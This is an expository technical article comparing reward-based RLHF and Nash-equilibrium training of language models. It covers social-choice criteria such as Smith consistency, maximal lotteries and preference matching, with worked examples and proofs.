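# Smith consistency and preference matching as criteria for aligning language models by Nash equilibrium

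## Preferences between answers, majority votes, and two ways to train on them

Smith consistency and preference matching are two criteria for how a language model trained on human comparisons should behave when the people who made the comparisons disagree. Smith consistency requires the model to give only answers from the smallest group of answers that each win a majority vote against every answer outside the group. Preference matching requires the model to give each answer in proportion to how strongly people prefer it, so if 51% of people favour one of two answers, the model gives that answer 51% of the time.

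After a language model has learned to continue text, developers use comparisons between answers to adjust it towards those that people like. Nobody can write down in advance what makes an answer good, so developers show an annotator a prompt and two answers and ask which is better. Annotators often differ. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two earlier labelling efforts with trained staff. Some of this disagreement is carelessness, but some prompts have no correct answer. One of their examples is "Please suggest a drink", where one answer proposes coffee and the other tea.

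### Pairwise preference and the Bradley–Terry model

For a fixed prompt, the pairwise preference P(a over b) is the share of people who prefer answer a to answer b, or equivalently the probability that a randomly chosen person does. P(a over b) and P(b over a) sum to 1, and by convention P(a over a) is 1/2.

A thousand possible answers make about half a million pairs, and annotators can label only a few of them. Developers therefore need a model that fills in the rest. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a single numerical score, its reward r, and that

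P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

Suppose coffee has reward 1, tea 0 and water −1. Then 73% of people prefer coffee to tea, and 73% prefer tea to water. Each preference has odds of 2.7 to 1, and the model multiplies them to get 7.4 to 1, so 88% must prefer coffee to water. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding ten to every reward leaves these percentages unchanged. A 51:49 split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.04.

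This is an assumption about people, and it can fail even when their views look orderly. If 90% prefer a to b and 90% prefer b to c, the model implies that almost 99% prefer a to c. The true figure could be 85%, and no three scores would then reproduce all three percentages.

### Training on a reward

In reward-based training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit r by maximum likelihood, finding the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. A neural network computes each score from the text of the prompt and the answer, so it can also score answers that no annotator has seen.

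The language model then trains against that score. Call the model's probability distribution over answers to a prompt its policy, π, and let μ be a reference model, normally the same model before this stage. The objective is to choose π so as to maximise

E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π, μ),

where y is an answer drawn from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y) − log μ(y) over those answers. It is zero when the policy equals the reference model and grows as the two part. The coefficient τ sets the price of moving away. Developers include the penalty because the fitted reward is only a guess, and a policy that pushes hard enough on it finds answers whose high scores people would not endorse.

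Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with the 51:49 case, where even a reward that matches the split exactly leads to a model that never gives the answer 49% of people wanted. With the penalty, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to μ(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). If the reference model μ gives equal probability to two answers whose rewards differ by 0.04, the optimal policy splits about 60:40 at τ = 0.1 and about 98:2 under the weaker penalty of τ = 0.01.

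Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, observe that τ is typically small in practice and study the limit as it goes to zero. Many of the theorems about both training methods describe that limit, but a real training run always has some penalty and stops before reaching an optimum.

### Training towards an equilibrium

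The alternative uses ideas from game theory, and rock-paper-scissors illustrates nearly all of them. A win scores 1, a loss 0 and a draw 1/2. The two players' scores always sum to 1, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Subtracting 1/2 from every score makes the sum zero without changing what either player wants to do, so game theorists treat this as a zero-sum game.

A pure strategy is a fixed throw, such as always rock. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to several throws. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Two players who both always throw rock are not in equilibrium, because either could switch to paper and win. Throwing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each is not an equilibrium strategy either, because paper scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.625 against it. The only equilibrium is for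 both players to throw each option a third of the time, since every reply then scores exactly 1/2 and neither player can gain by switching.

The game is symmetric, meaning that both players have the same throws and the same scores for them. A player who copies the opponent's strategy scores 1/2 on average, because rock against paper is as likely as paper against rock, and those two scores sum to 1. Since either player can copy the other, no strategy guarantees more than 1/2, and none can hold an opponent below 1/2. By John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, the best score a player can guarantee equals the lowest score to which an opponent can hold that player, so both are 1/2, which is the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy is therefore one that scores at least 1/2 against every strategy.

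Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, put answers in place of throws and pairwise preference in place of the scores. Their method, Nash training or NLHF, looks for the policy π that solves

max over π, min over π′, of E[P(y over y′)],

with y drawn from π and y′ from a rival policy π′. The solution is a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other policy. The rival exists only for training, and users meet one model.

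Unlike reward-based training, this game uses the preference itself as the payoff. A neural network estimates that preference by reading both answers together, so the estimates need not follow the Bradley–Terry pattern. The policy also has no fixed target, because how good an answer is depends on the rival's answer. In practice, Munos and colleagues also penalise each policy by τ times its divergence from the reference model, and they prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. Without the penalty, the equilibrium is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin.

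The two objectives often have the same solution. If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, the answer with the highest reward wins a majority against each of the others, and Liu and colleagues show that as the penalties vanish, both methods converge to always giving that answer. In the 51:49 case with only two answers, neither method gives the answer that the 49% prefer in that limit.

### Cycles, winners and the Smith set

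The methods give different results when majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and philosopher, described how this can happen even when each person's preferences are consistent. For example, a population might consist of three equal groups that rank three answers 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, from best to worst. Two thirds of the population then prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1.

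No reward can represent this cycle, with or without the Bradley–Terry formula, since it would need r(1) > r(2) > r(3) > r(1). The Nash game still has an equilibrium. As in rock-paper-scissors, it gives each answer a third of the time, although the winning margins here are smaller.

Munos and colleagues build a similar example to show how differently the methods respond to small changes. Each of three types of people has a firm view on one pair of answers and is indifferent about the other two pairs, and together their preferences form a cycle. If one type's share of the population is slightly below one third, by an amount ε, reward-based training gives answer 1 exclusively. If that share is slightly above one third, it gives answer 2 exclusively. The equilibrium barely moves. Answers 1 and 2 each get 1/3 + ε/2 and answer 3 gets 1/3 − ε, so for ε = 0.03 the shares are roughly 35%, 35% and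 30%. The example is built to be close to balanced, and it does not show how often real preferences look like this.

Three definitions organise the cases.

- A Condorcet winner is an answer that a majority prefers to each other answer, taken one at a time. There can be at most one.
- A Condorcet cycle is a ring of three or more answers in which each beats the next by majority and the last beats the first.
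- The Smith set, which takes its name from the mathematician John H. Smith, is the smallest non-empty group of answers whose every member beats every answer outside the group by majority.

Majority preferences can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues give a table of four answers in which answer 1 beats 2 with 51%, 2 beats 3 with 51% and 3 beats 1 with 54%, while answer 4 beats each of them with between 51% and 53%. Because of the cycle, no reward can respect every majority, but answer 4 is the Condorcet winner, and the Nash equilibrium always gives that answer. The equilibrium is a mixed strategy only when there is no Condorcet winner.

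A Smith set always exists, because the set of all answers has nothing outside it to beat and so satisfies the condition. It is also unique. Suppose two groups each beat every answer outside themselves, and neither contains the other. Then each group has an answer that the other lacks, and these two answers would have to beat each other, which is impossible. So of any two such groups, one contains the other, and the Smith set is the smallest.

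For example, suppose 42% of people rank four answers 4-1-2-3, 33% rank them 2-3-1-4 and 25% rank them 3-1-2-4. The table gives the share of people who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | 67% | 42% | 58% |
| **2** | 33% | – | 75% | 58% |
| **3** | 58% | 25% | – | 58% |
| **4** | 42% | 42% | 42% | – |

To find the Smith set, we start with an answer that wins at least as many contests as any other, since such an answer always belongs to the set. Here we can start with answer 1, which wins two. We then repeatedly add any answer that beats a member of the group. Answer 3 joins because it beats 1, and answer 2 joins because it beats 3. Answer 4 beats nothing, so the Smith set is {1, 2, 3}. These three answers form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner.

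The equilibrium of this game gives answer 1 50% of the time, answer 2 16% of the time and answer 3 34% of the time. It scores exactly 50% against each of those three answers and 58% against answer 4. It never gives answer 4, the favourite of the largest group, because everyone else ranks it last. Reward-based training without a penalty would always give answer 1. When annotators compare every pair equally often, a fitted Bradley–Terry reward orders answers by their average share of the vote against the rest, and answer 1 leads answer 2 on that measure by a third of a percentage point.

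Liu and colleagues prove that any set of answers divides, in exactly one way, into ranked groups. Each group is either a single answer or a cycle, and every member of a higher group beats every member of a lower one. The Smith set is the top group, and they also prove that the solution of the Nash game gives positive probability only to answers in this group. In the table, the top group is {1, 2, 3} and the group below it is {4}.

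These theorems assume there are no ties: for any two different answers, P(a over b) is not exactly 1/2. If two answers split people evenly and both beat everything else, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium, so there is no unique equilibrium for a theorem to describe. Liu and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that an odd number of annotators cannot tie, and that a more precise comparison can settle any tie that does arise. This is a reasonable defence for exact ties, but it does not make narrow majorities informative. The definitions treat 50.1% and 99% alike, as one answer beating another, so whether an answer belongs to the Smith set can depend on a difference that a new sample of annotators would reverse.

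### Where the question came from

Economists and mathematicians have long studied how to combine conflicting rankings into one decision, a field called social choice theory. The theory applies to language models because fitting one reward to many people's judgements is already a way of combining them. In the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy readings of a common truth. If the disagreements are genuine, fitting the reward combines people's preferences by a rule that nobody chose.

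Game-theoretic training grew out of a related complaint about models that turn score differences into preference probabilities, as Bradley–Terry does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that these models cannot represent cyclic preferences, though human feedback may well contain them. It credits Wang and colleagues (2023) with first posing the learning problem as a search for an equilibrium between two policies. In December 2023, Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published the penalised version and an algorithm for language models. They argued, mainly from constructed examples like the one above, that the equilibrium suits diverse preferences better, but they did not show that it satisfies any general criterion.

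Five statisticians and mathematicians, Kaizhao Liu, Qi Long, Zhekun Shi, Weijie Su and Jiancong Xiao, took up that task in two 2025 papers. Long, Su and Xiao had also helped write the 2024 paper that proposed preference matching, so much of the formal work on both criteria comes from overlapping groups of authors. Their *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* paper contains the results on cycles, ranked groups and equilibria. In the companion paper, *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that the payoff need not be the raw preference. They first apply an arbitrary function Ψ to the preference, then ask which choices of Ψ keep every equilibrium inside the Smith set and whether any choice makes the equilibrium match preferences.

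## The case for staying inside the Smith set

It matters which payoffs keep a model inside the Smith set only if there is a good reason to want it there. Supporters of the criterion argue from majority rule, and their argument is simplest when one answer beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) makes the case with an example of five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue wins 3–2 against both red and green. Yet reward-based training without a penalty leads to a model that always gives red, because red has the highest average share of the vote. Red collects seven of its ten possible votes (five against green, two against blue), while blue collects six. If green were not on the list, the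 model would give blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a model should give the answer that most people put first, and that adding an option everyone ranks below red should not change the answer from blue to red. The economist Eric Maskin similarly appeals to a "majority will principle" when he argues for Condorcet voting over plurality, runoff and ranked-choice elections.

The same reasoning applies to a group of answers when no single answer wins every vote. Suppose every answer in the group beats every answer outside it, and the model gives an outside answer. For each member of the group, a majority would prefer that member to the model's answer, even if the members form a cycle. Each member of a cycle loses to another answer, but that answer is also in the group. Switching from an outside answer to one that a majority prefers can lead into the group, and no later majority vote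 leads back out. Anyone who defends the outside answer needs a reason strong enough to override the majority in its votes against every member.

*The Condorcet set*, a paper by Klaus Nehring, Marcus Pivato and Clemens Puppe, adds a more formal reason. Suppose a society must choose a single ranking of all the answers. If the majority preferences form a cycle, no ranking can agree with all of them. The society can still reject a ranking if another agrees with the majority on all the same pairs and on at least one more. Several rankings usually survive, and the answers that rank first in at least one of them are exactly the Smith set.

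Half of this is easy to check, assuming no ties. If a ranking places an answer directly above one that beats it, swapping the two respects one more majority and leaves every other pair in the same order. So in a surviving ranking each answer beats the one directly below it, and a chain of majority wins runs from the top answer to every other answer. The top answer must therefore be in the Smith set, because no answer outside the set beats one inside it, and a chain starting outside could never reach the answers inside.

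### Where the criterion and the equilibrium rule came from

The statistician I. J. Good published the definition in *A note on condorcet sets* (1971). He writes about voters choosing between political platforms, and considers groups in which each platform beats every platform outside the group. Several groups can qualify at once. For example, if P beats Q and R, and Q beats R, then both {P} and {P, Q} qualify. Good therefore takes the minimal group, calls it the Condorcet set, and shows that there is never more than one.

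His proof that a smallest qualifying group always exists has a gap. The proof removes platforms one at a time, always choosing one that beats no other remaining platform. But one of his examples has two rings of three platforms, and every platform in the first ring beats every platform in the second. Every platform in this example beats at least one other, so the procedure can't start. The claim is still true, because the qualifying groups are nested and there are finitely many of them, so one must be the smallest.

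Good also lets the required majority vary, which bears on the worry that the definition treats 50.1% and 99% alike. His version is the smallest group whose every member beats every outsider with at least a share p of the vote. Raising p can only enlarge the group. In the earlier population of 42%, 33% and 25%, the Smith set is {1, 2, 3}, and each of those answers beats answer 4 with 58%, so requiring 60% brings answer 4 back in. A higher p makes the result less sensitive to who was sampled, but it excludes fewer answers.

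The name comes from Smith (1973), *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, which is mainly about voting rules that award points for each place on a ballot. Smith also proposed that if every member of a group beats every candidate outside it, a collective ranking should place that group above the rest. He did not single out the smallest such group, but the decision theorist Peter Fishburn did in 1977 and named the resulting principle after Smith.

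The equilibrium rule has a separate history. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, trace maximal lotteries to the French mathematician Germain Kreweras, who published the idea in 1965. His version counts only which option wins each pairwise contest, not the margin. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, independently used pairwise votes to construct a lottery that society likes at least as much as every other lottery, and drew the winner from it. He allowed the payoff to be any odd function of the majority margin, which includes both Kreweras's version and the margin itself.

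This choice affects the result. In the population split 42%, 33% and 25%, the game that Nash training uses assigns probabilities of 50%, 16% and 34% to answers 1, 2 and 3, whereas Kreweras's game assigns each a probability of one third. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists later rediscovered the rule or close variants of it.

### How a set of answers splits into ranked groups

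Liu and colleagues' decomposition theorem shows that when no two answers tie, they fall into ranked groups with the Smith set at the top. Each group is either a single answer or a set of answers joined by a cycle that passes through all of them. Repeatedly finding and removing the Smith set of the remaining answers gives the groups in order. The computation needed to find the top group grows with the square of the number of answers, and for the whole ranking it grows with the cube.

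A group G of several answers must form one ring. No part of G beats all the rest of G, since that part would then have been a smaller group. So no single member beats all the others, and G must contain at least one ring. Suppose the longest ring misses some members of G.

- If a missing answer beats some answers on the ring and loses to others, there is a place on the ring where it loses to one answer and beats the next. It fits between them, and the ring was not the longest.
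- Otherwise each missing answer either beats the whole ring or loses to all of it. Some answer l that loses to the ring must then beat some answer w that beats the ring, or else part of G would beat all the rest. Any ring member beats l, l beats w, and w beats the next ring member, so both l and w fit in, and again the ring was not the longest.

A group can never have exactly two members, because one of them would beat the other and the two would form separate groups.

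### Why the basic game never leaves the top group

In the basic game, the payoff is the pairwise preference, with no KL penalty. An equilibrium policy scores at least 1/2 against every policy. Let S be the Smith set, and suppose an equilibrium policy π gives the answers outside S a total probability q > 0.

1. Build a rival π′ from π by deleting the outside answers and scaling up the rest so that the probabilities sum to 1. (If q = 1 nothing remains to scale up, so let π′ always give some answer in S.)
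2. Let the two policies play each other. With probability 1 − q, π gives an answer in S. In those rounds both policies draw from the same distribution, so π′ scores 1/2 on average.
3. With probability q, π gives an outside answer. Everything π′ gives is in S and beats every outside answer, so in those rounds π′ scores more than 1/2.
4. Overall, π′ scores more than 1/2. The scores sum to 1, so π scores less than 1/2 against π′ and cannot be an equilibrium policy.

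Hence q is zero. For example, in the same 42–33–25 population, a policy might give answers 1 to 4 with probabilities 40%, 20%, 30% and 10%. Deleting answer 4 produces a rival policy that scores 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.508 against the original.

The argument requires only two facts about the payoff: the two players' scores sum to 1, and an answer that wins a majority scores more than 1/2. It holds even if there are ties inside S. Many payoffs other than the raw preference lack one of these properties, so whether the equilibrium stays inside S must be checked separately for them.

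The argument also fails under the KL penalty. In the penalised game, the equilibrium gives each answer y a probability proportional to μ(y) · exp(s(y)/τ), where s(y) is the share of the vote that y wins against the equilibrium policy. The exponential is never zero, so every answer that the reference model μ can produce keeps some probability. If μ gives the four answers in the example equal probability, answer 4 gets about 13% at τ = 0.1 and about 0.01% at τ = 0.01. Strict Smith consistency therefore holds only in the limit as τ goes to zero, which a training run can approach but not reach.

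### When the equilibrium is a single answer

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the game has a pure equilibrium if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, and that this equilibrium is then the only one. If an answer is a Condorcet winner, it makes up the whole Smith set, so by the argument above every equilibrium strategy gives it all the probability. Conversely, suppose always giving answer y is an equilibrium strategy. Then y scores at least 1/2 against every other answer. Since there are no ties, a majority prefers y to each of them, so y is the Condorcet winner.

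A mixed equilibrium must use at least three answers. If it used only a and b, and a beat b, then always giving a would score more than 1/2 against it. So when the Smith set has exactly three members, the equilibrium uses all of them.

The theorem guarantees much of what supporters of majority rule want. When one answer beats every other in pairwise majority votes, the model gives that answer, and it varies its answers only when majority preferences form a cycle. People who think the model should sometimes give the answer a 49% minority prefers will see this as a defect.

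### How much the Smith set lets through

When the Smith set has four or more answers, the equilibrium may leave some of them out. Liu and colleagues give this example, in which each entry is the share of people who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **2** | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **3** | 2/3 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
| **4** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |

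Answer 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1, so the four answers form a cycle and all of them are in the Smith set. The only equilibrium policy gives answers 1, 2 and 3 a third of the time each and never gives answer 4. Against that policy, answer 4 scores (2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3)/3, or about 44%, while the other three each score 50%.

The equilibrium satisfies a stricter standard than Smith consistency. Suppose three people rank four answers, where d is the same text as a with a spelling mistake in it. Their rankings are a-d-b-c, b-c-a-d and c-a-d-b. All three prefer a to d, while d beats b, b beats c and c beats a by two votes to one. The four answers form a cycle, so the Smith set contains all of them. A model that always gave d would therefore be Smith consistent, even though everyone prefers the correctly spelled version.

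Voting theorists know this weakness well. Felix Brandt notes in his lecture slides *Tournament Solutions* that the top cycle, another name for the Smith set, is so large that it can include Pareto-dominated options, which everyone ranks below some other option.

Using a smaller group, the uncovered set, removes the problem. Answer x covers answer y if x beats y and everything that y beats. The uncovered set contains the answers that no other answer covers, and it always lies inside the Smith set. Here a covers d, because d beats only b, and a beats both b and d. Nothing covers a, b or c, so they form the uncovered set.

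If everyone prefers a to d, then a covers d, because anyone who prefers d to some answer x must also prefer a to x, and so a wins every contest that d wins. Brandt, Geist and Harrenstein (2016) prove a converse in *A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality*. If we know only which answer wins each contest, and not how individuals voted, then the answers guaranteed not to be Pareto-dominated are exactly the uncovered ones. Any rule that uses only the winners and must never choose a unanimously worse answer therefore has to stay in the uncovered set, which Smith consistency does not ensure.

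The equilibrium of the basic game also never gives an answer that everyone ranks below some other answer, but for a different reason. Suppose everyone prefers a to d, and a policy π gives d with probability q. Against every possible answer, a scores at least as well as d, and against d itself a scores 1 where d scores 1/2. So a's score against π is higher than d's by at least q/2. In equilibrium no answer scores more than 1/2 against π, and every answer that π gives scores exactly 1/2. If q were positive, d would score 1/2 and a would score more, so q must be 0. With the three rankings above, the equilibrium gives a, b and c a third of the time each, and d scores only a third against it.

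However, the equilibrium does not always stay in the uncovered set. Because the game counts margins, a covered answer can earn some probability if it wins one contest by far more than the answer that covers it does. The equilibrium still never gives any probability to unanimously worse answers or answers outside the Smith set.

Smith consistency is best read as a minimum requirement. It excludes fewer answers as the Smith set grows, and none when the set contains every answer. Liu and colleagues point out that if a coin toss decided each contest between two answers, the probability that all the answers form one cycle, and so all belong to the Smith set, would approach 1 as the number of answers grows. Maximal lotteries tend to be more selective. Brandl and colleagues report simulations with up to 30 options in which the lottery gave a positive probability to fewer than four on average, under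 several assumptions about how voters' preferences arise.

### The axioms that single out maximal lotteries

The equilibrium can also be justified without starting from majority rule. Brandl and colleagues show that choosing the equilibrium is the only rule that meets two requirements on how it should behave when the group of voters or the list of options changes.

Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups of people would each choose the same lottery, the two groups together also choose it. For a language model, this means that if the judgements of two teams of annotators separately support the same policy, their pooled judgements should support it too.

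Answers are clones if no voter ranks any other answer between them. Composition-consistency requires that these near-identical answers together get the probability that one of them would get alone, and that they divide it in the same proportions as if they were the only options. Cloning-consistency is weaker and requires only that clones not change the probabilities of the other answers.

In the misspelt answer example, a and d are clones because all three people rank d directly below a. Without d, the rankings are a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, the standard Condorcet cycle, so each answer gets a third. Everyone prefers a to d, so a takes all of their shared third. This gives a, b and c a third each and d nothing, as in the game.

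Reward-based training fails this test in the example of the five people and their colours. Green is a clone of red, though everyone prefers red to green, and adding it changes the reward-trained model's answer from blue to red. The equilibrium gives blue with or without green. A language model can express one opinion in thousands of wordings, so one that favours opinions with more wordings would be following a poor rule. The guarantee covers only exact clones, and paraphrases that some people rank differently against the alternatives need separate treatment.

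No rule that names a set of winners without probabilities can satisfy both population-consistency and cloning-consistency. Brandl and colleagues connect this conflict to an eighteenth-century dispute. The Chevalier de Borda's rule, which gives points for each place on a ballot, combines electorates well but can pass over a Condorcet winner. Among rules without lotteries, those that always choose the Condorcet winner cannot be population-consistent. Allowing lotteries removes the conflict, and maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. Replacing composition-consistency with cloning-consistency and Condorcet-consistency gives the same rule. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which applies voting rules to comparisons between AI agents, reports that maximal lotteries are also agenda-consistent, so removing options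 that the lottery never uses leaves it unchanged.

A newer version of the theorem for finite electorates, in Brandl and Brandt's *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026), requires among other things that duplicating every voter changes nothing, that adding a single voter can always settle a tie, and that the supply of possible options is unlimited. With any fixed, finite number of options from five upwards, other rules meet the same requirements but sometimes choose lotteries that are not maximal. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible answers, so strictly the theorem does not apply to it. But Brandl and Brandt add that the requirements still keep a rule approximately within the set of maximal lotteries, and the number of possible texts is so large that the gap is unlikely to matter.

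A practical objection is that the rule relies on chance. Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery would be highly controversial in a presidential election, but they think it suits small, recurring decisions, such as where colleagues have lunch or what an internet radio station plays next. A model that answers the same question for many users is much more like the radio station, at least when the question is a matter of taste.

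A harder objection is to composition-consistency itself, and random dictatorship illustrates it. This rule picks a voter at random and returns that voter's favourite answer. It satisfies population-consistency and cloning-consistency, and when 51% of voters prefer one of two answers, it returns that answer 51% of the time. But it violates both composition-consistency and Condorcet-consistency.

Suppose half of a population prefers answer a to two clones, b and b′, and the other half prefers both clones to a. Everyone in the first half prefers b to b′, but two thirds of the second half prefer b′ to b. Random dictatorship picks b′ a third of the time and b a sixth of the time, because only people who rank a clone first affect the split between the clones. Yet two thirds of the whole population prefer b to b′. A composition-consistent rule counts everyone's preference between the clones, including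 that of people who prefer a to both.

One can reasonably argue that it should not count, because the choice between b and b′ should be left to the people who want one of them. On that view, the axioms that lead to the equilibrium already favour the majority too much.

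## The case for matching the spread of preferences

Random dictatorship gives each answer with probability equal to the share of people who rank it first, which is close to what supporters of proportional answers want. If 51% of people prefer coffee and 49% prefer tea, a model that always suggests coffee fails the same 49% every time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that a small shift in opinion would make the model always suggest tea.

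The argument for matching the split is about fairness, since matching spreads the disappointment across both groups instead of assigning all of it to one. It does not please more people. If users split 51:49 between two answers, a randomly chosen user gets the answer they prefer 51% of the time from a model that always gives the majority answer, and 50.02% of the time (0.51² + 0.49²) from one that matches the split.

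Xiao and colleagues also argue that proportions matter for advice. They give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where the decision might depend on whether customers split 90:10 or 20:80. The example is weak because a chain that asks once gets one randomly drawn recommendation, and would be better off knowing the percentages. Matching makes more sense for a model that makes the same small suggestion to thousands of people.

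### The matching policy

Xiao and colleagues call a policy preference matching if it gives each answer y with probability

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r(y′)) over all answers y′).

With the earlier rewards of 1 for coffee, 0 for tea and −1 for water, the policy suggests coffee 67% of the time, tea 24% and water 9%. Of the times it suggests coffee or tea, 73% are coffee, which equals the share of people who prefer coffee to tea. The same holds for every other pair.

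The formula comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists. Under that model, π(y) is also the share of people who would pick y first from the whole list.

### Why the KL penalty misses the target

The KL-penalised optimum is proportional to μ(y) · exp(r(y)/τ), so it depends on the reference model's probabilities μ(y) as well as the rewards. For example, if the reference model suggests coffee 20% of the time, tea 70% and water 10%, the optimum gives tea a higher probability than the rewards alone would.

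| Policy | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Matching policy | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| KL penalty, τ = 1 | 42% | 55% | 3% |
| KL penalty, τ = 0.44 | 73% | 27% | 0.4% |
| KL penalty, τ = 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |

At τ = 1 the model suggests tea most often, although 73% of people prefer coffee to tea. At τ = 0.44 coffee and tea appear in the right ratio, but water almost disappears. No value of τ gives the right ratio of tea to water, because people prefer tea to water by 2.7 to 1, the reference model already suggests them at 7 to 1, and adding the reward can only raise that ratio.

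More generally, the KL-penalised optimum equals the matching policy only if log μ(y) = (1 − 1/τ) · r(y) plus a constant. At τ = 1 this requires a reference model that gives every answer the same probability, which no language model does. For τ below 1, the reference model would have to give higher probability to answers that people like less. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with other divergences does not remove the bias. Stopping training early reduces the bias, but the training objective is still the wrong one.

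Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, when the model all but ignores the minority's preference. A small τ can cause it even if the reference model favors neither answer. At τ = 0.1, a 70:30 split becomes more than 99.9% to one answer. A lopsided reference model can also cause it. When they generated pairs of answers to the same prompt, the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

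They suspect that length is part of the reason. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so at an average of 70% per token, ten extra tokens make an answer about 35 times less likely. Two answers that express the same opinion, such as recommending coffee, can therefore have very different probabilities if their lengths differ.

The calculations behind the criticism of τ assume a reward that reproduces people's preferences exactly. But a fitted reward may be wrong about how strong those preferences are, and Xiao and colleagues accept that dividing it by τ might then correct its scale.

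### Deriving the regulariser

Xiao and colleagues then ask which regulariser would lead to the matching policy. Take one prompt with k possible answers, and let r_i and π_i be the reward and probability of answer i. Add to each reward a term R(π_i) that depends only on how often the model gives the answer, and choose the probabilities to maximise

the sum of π_i · (r_i + R(π_i)), with the π_i summing to 1.

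At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help. The derivative with respect to π_i must therefore equal the same number, λ, for every answer:

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i · R′(π_i) = λ.

We want the maximum to be the matching policy, π_i = exp(r_i)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(r_j) over all answers. Taking logarithms gives r_i = log π_i + log Z, and substituting this gives

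R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + c,

where c = λ − log Z is the same for every answer. The left side is the derivative of π · R(π). Integrating both sides gives π · R(π) = −π log π + (1 + c)π + C2, and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C1 + C2/π, with C1 = 1 + c.

(Xiao and colleagues differentiate once more to remove c and solve πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0, which has the same solutions.)

The constants C1 and C2 do not affect training, because C1 adds the same amount to every policy's score and C2/π averages to k · C2 for every policy. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the Shannon entropy, which measures how widely a distribution is spread. The objective is therefore the expected reward plus an entropy bonus.

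The converse also holds. Substituting r_i = log π*_i + log Z, where π* is the matching policy, turns the objective into log Z − KL(π, π*), which is largest when π = π*. Both directions assume that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the optimum.

In the drinks example, always suggesting coffee scores 1 from reward and 0 from entropy. Suggesting each drink a third of the time scores 0 from reward and 1.10 from entropy. The matching policy has the highest total of any policy, 1.41, with 0.58 from reward and 0.83 from entropy.

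Entropy bonuses were already familiar in reinforcement learning, where practitioners adjust the weight of the bonus to improve performance. The theorem instead requires a weight of exactly 1. With a weight of 0.1, the model would suggest coffee more than 99.9% of the time.

### Making it work on real text

The method damaged the models' writing when applied directly. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises when a model gives its own words lower probability. Higher perplexity usually indicates worse text. On 12,500 test prompts, OPT-1.3B, a small open model from 2022, reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after training with the KL penalty. Llama-2-7B, a larger open model from 2023, reached 7.15, compared with 5.48 with the penalty, and one of its outputs repeated the word "thank" over and over.

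The likely cause is the number of possible texts. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which makes about 2.5 billion texts of two tokens and vastly more longer ones, nearly all of them nonsense. If a sensible answer has a reward 10 points above gibberish, the matching policy gives it 22,000 times as much probability as any one nonsense text. But nonsense texts outnumber sensible ones by far more than that, so together they would still get most of the probability. The KL penalty, though it biases the model, prevents this because the reference model gives nonsense almost no probability.

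The conditional version uses the reference model μ mainly to decide what counts as natural text. If μ(y) is at least a threshold α, training applies the entropy term, −log π(y). Otherwise it applies the KL term, −log(π(y)/μ(y)). In theory, the model π then matches preferences among the answers at or above the threshold, for any α. The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At most ten whole answers can each have a probability of 0.1 or more, so these values make sense only if training applies them token by token. The theorem, however, is about whole answers.

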